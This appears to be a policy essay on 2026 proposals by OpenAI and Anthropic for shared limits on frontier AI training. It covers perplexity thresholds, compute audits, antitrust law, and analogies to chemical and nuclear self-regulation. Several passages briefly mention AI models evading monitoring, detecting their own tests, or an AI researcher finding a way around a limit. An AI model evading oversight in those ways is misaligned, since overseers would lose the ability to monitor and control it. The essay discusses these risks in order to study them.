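OpenAI began calling for joint restraint in September 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). At a staff meeting, Altman reportedly raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) offered to start building industry standards "with or without government support".

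In November Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually quote the logarithm, called the loss. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

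Pachocki published pretraining loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which ones. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as the loss falls.

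He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

Altman and Brockman made this company policy on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Its two principles are that the industry should limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, loosening the limits only as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers should have to show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. Altman and Brockman argue that careful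 companies fall behind without shared rules, and they say OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the post leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, and what would happen to a company that didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That's harsh for an opening offer, and publishing the loss figures gave rivals useful information that a company seeking only good publicity could have kept to itself. But the game's outcome depends on the missing details. Without a checker, neither developer can tell whether the other has paused, and without a consequence, each can still gain by cheating.

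### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss reflects only pretraining, so it misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning (RL). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures, with Anthropic's own score for overall capability:

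| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that companies would put more effort into RL, which he considers riskier for alignment. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

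Comparing companies is hard too. David Manheim, who posted the LessWrong discussion of Pachocki's proposal, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one splits it into 12 fragments and the other into 15, their losses per fragment are 1.0 and 0.8, and the second looks much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this difference. The two companies currently each test on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the levels.

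Besides loss, Kaplan would track overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers than loss is, but they are harder to measure, and measuring evasion depends on tests that a model may detect. oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers related measures of how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations verify these figures from inside the company.

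### Who could check a slowdown

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an absurd way to cheat a perplexity limit. A company could train a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would spot this at once but might miss subtler tricks, and some changes in method would be hard to classify as cheating or honest research.

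They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a pause and save them for later. If the pause ended, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump most of the way back to the old trend. RL alone might produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find a way around the limit. Even so, they support OpenAI's proposal, provided a reasonable third party does the judging, because any delay gives more time and the companies could amend a basic standard later.

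In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose auditing how AI companies use their computing power. Each company would log every job on its chips, and auditors would verify what share of the computing power went to making models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

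| Proposal | What it would measure | Who would check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shared limits | Perplexity, other tests, and whether people can monitor the model | Nobody named | First limit and consequences |
| Anthropic's measures | Loss, capability, evasion of monitoring, and AI's effect on research | Outside evaluators for some related figures | No agreed stopping point among companies |
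| Dean and Larsen's audits | Share of computing power spent on new capabilities | Auditors | Where to draw the line between capability research and other work |

While these proposals are under discussion, Anthropic has acted alone. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The company will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve later ones.

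Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 km/h when he needs to stop. Amodei himself proposes that a law require 60 to 90 days. The steps didn't obviously alarm investors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. In the version of the game with two stable outcomes, such moves can help by making a rival more confident that its own pause would be matched. A six-week delay is better evidence of this than a two-week one, because the company gives up more.

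### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally treat an agreement that only restricts output as illegal, whatever its motive, and a promise between OpenAI and Anthropic not to release a model before March would look a lot like one. Safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful and left that argument to Congress.

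Agreements about technology can also be illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel. A safety pause would have a much better purpose than keeping cars dirtier than they could be, but the case established that companies can form an illegal cartel by holding back technical development, even if they never discuss prices. EU law does allow some restrictive agreements whose benefits consumers share, so it might allow a well-designed pause.

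Kaplan says laboratories could adopt OpenAI's idea "individually", which is legally safer than a joint promise. Companies that independently choose the same policy don't break the Sherman Act, though a court may infer an agreement if they also meet privately and exchange sensitive figures. Publishing a loss curve is therefore less risky than sending it to a rival. A court would probably look more favourably on a safety test that an independent body applies to every developer than on a shared release date, because it would weigh the test's benefits against the harm to competition.

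Companies can also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and they can lobby together for a law. A federal law ordering the slowdown would be safest. Competition law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement to stop, but it gives companies little reason not to agree on common tests.

### Responsible Care: a promise without penalties

After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, public distrust spread to the whole chemical industry. The main US trade association responded in 1988 by adopting a programme called Responsible Care and making it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning, and largely reported their own progress.

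King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used a government register of toxic releases to follow 3,606 plants owned by 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant's total with the amount expected for a plant of its size and industry. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, since a firm can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what the programme requires.

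Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, reached a harsher result, estimating that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to account for possible differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. Neither study rules out that non-members copied good practices from members, which would hide some of the benefit. Pollution releases are also a poor measure of the risk of another disaster like Bhopal.

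The AI industry most resembles the chemical industry in its companies' motives and its lack of enforcement. One company's accident damages its rivals' reputations, so every company wants the industry to look careful but would like the others to pay for the precautions. The signatories of the Seoul commitments likewise faced no penalty for publishing their safety frameworks late or not at all. A handful of AI developers can watch one another more easily than hundreds of chemical firms could, but AI has nothing yet like the public register King and Lenox used, which recorded the same measurements for every firm.

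### Nuclear operators: peers, insurers and a regulator

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives, so a bad grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of peers who understand the details. The operators' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down.

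INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant in the early 1980s had seven automatic shutdowns a year and produced 63% of its maximum output. By 2010, he said, a typical plant had none and produced 91%. The regulator had also tightened its rules and operators had gained 30 years of experience, so INPO doesn't account for all of the improvement.

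The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) recounts that INPO criticised the plant for years while its managers did little. The regulator closed it in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked much better after the closure, when the plant was earning nothing. INPO sent the utility's board a scathing assessment, and senior executives soon left.

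Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they could teach a neighbour to run a reactor well without losing customers. This difference may matter less than it seems, because about half of US reactors later moved into competitive electricity markets, and Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found no sign that safety got worse.

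A bigger difference is that safety and profit usually went together at a nuclear plant, because a reactor that doesn't shut down unexpectedly sells more electricity. INPO mostly asked its members for improvements that were also profitable. It never had to persuade them to stop building a better reactor while a rival carried on. An AI company might likewise accept INPO-style inspections of its security and monitoring, because a break-in is expensive. Inspectors would find it much harder to enforce a halt in training. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to admit outside assessors, who can criticise what they find but can't raise a company's insurance premiums or halt its training.
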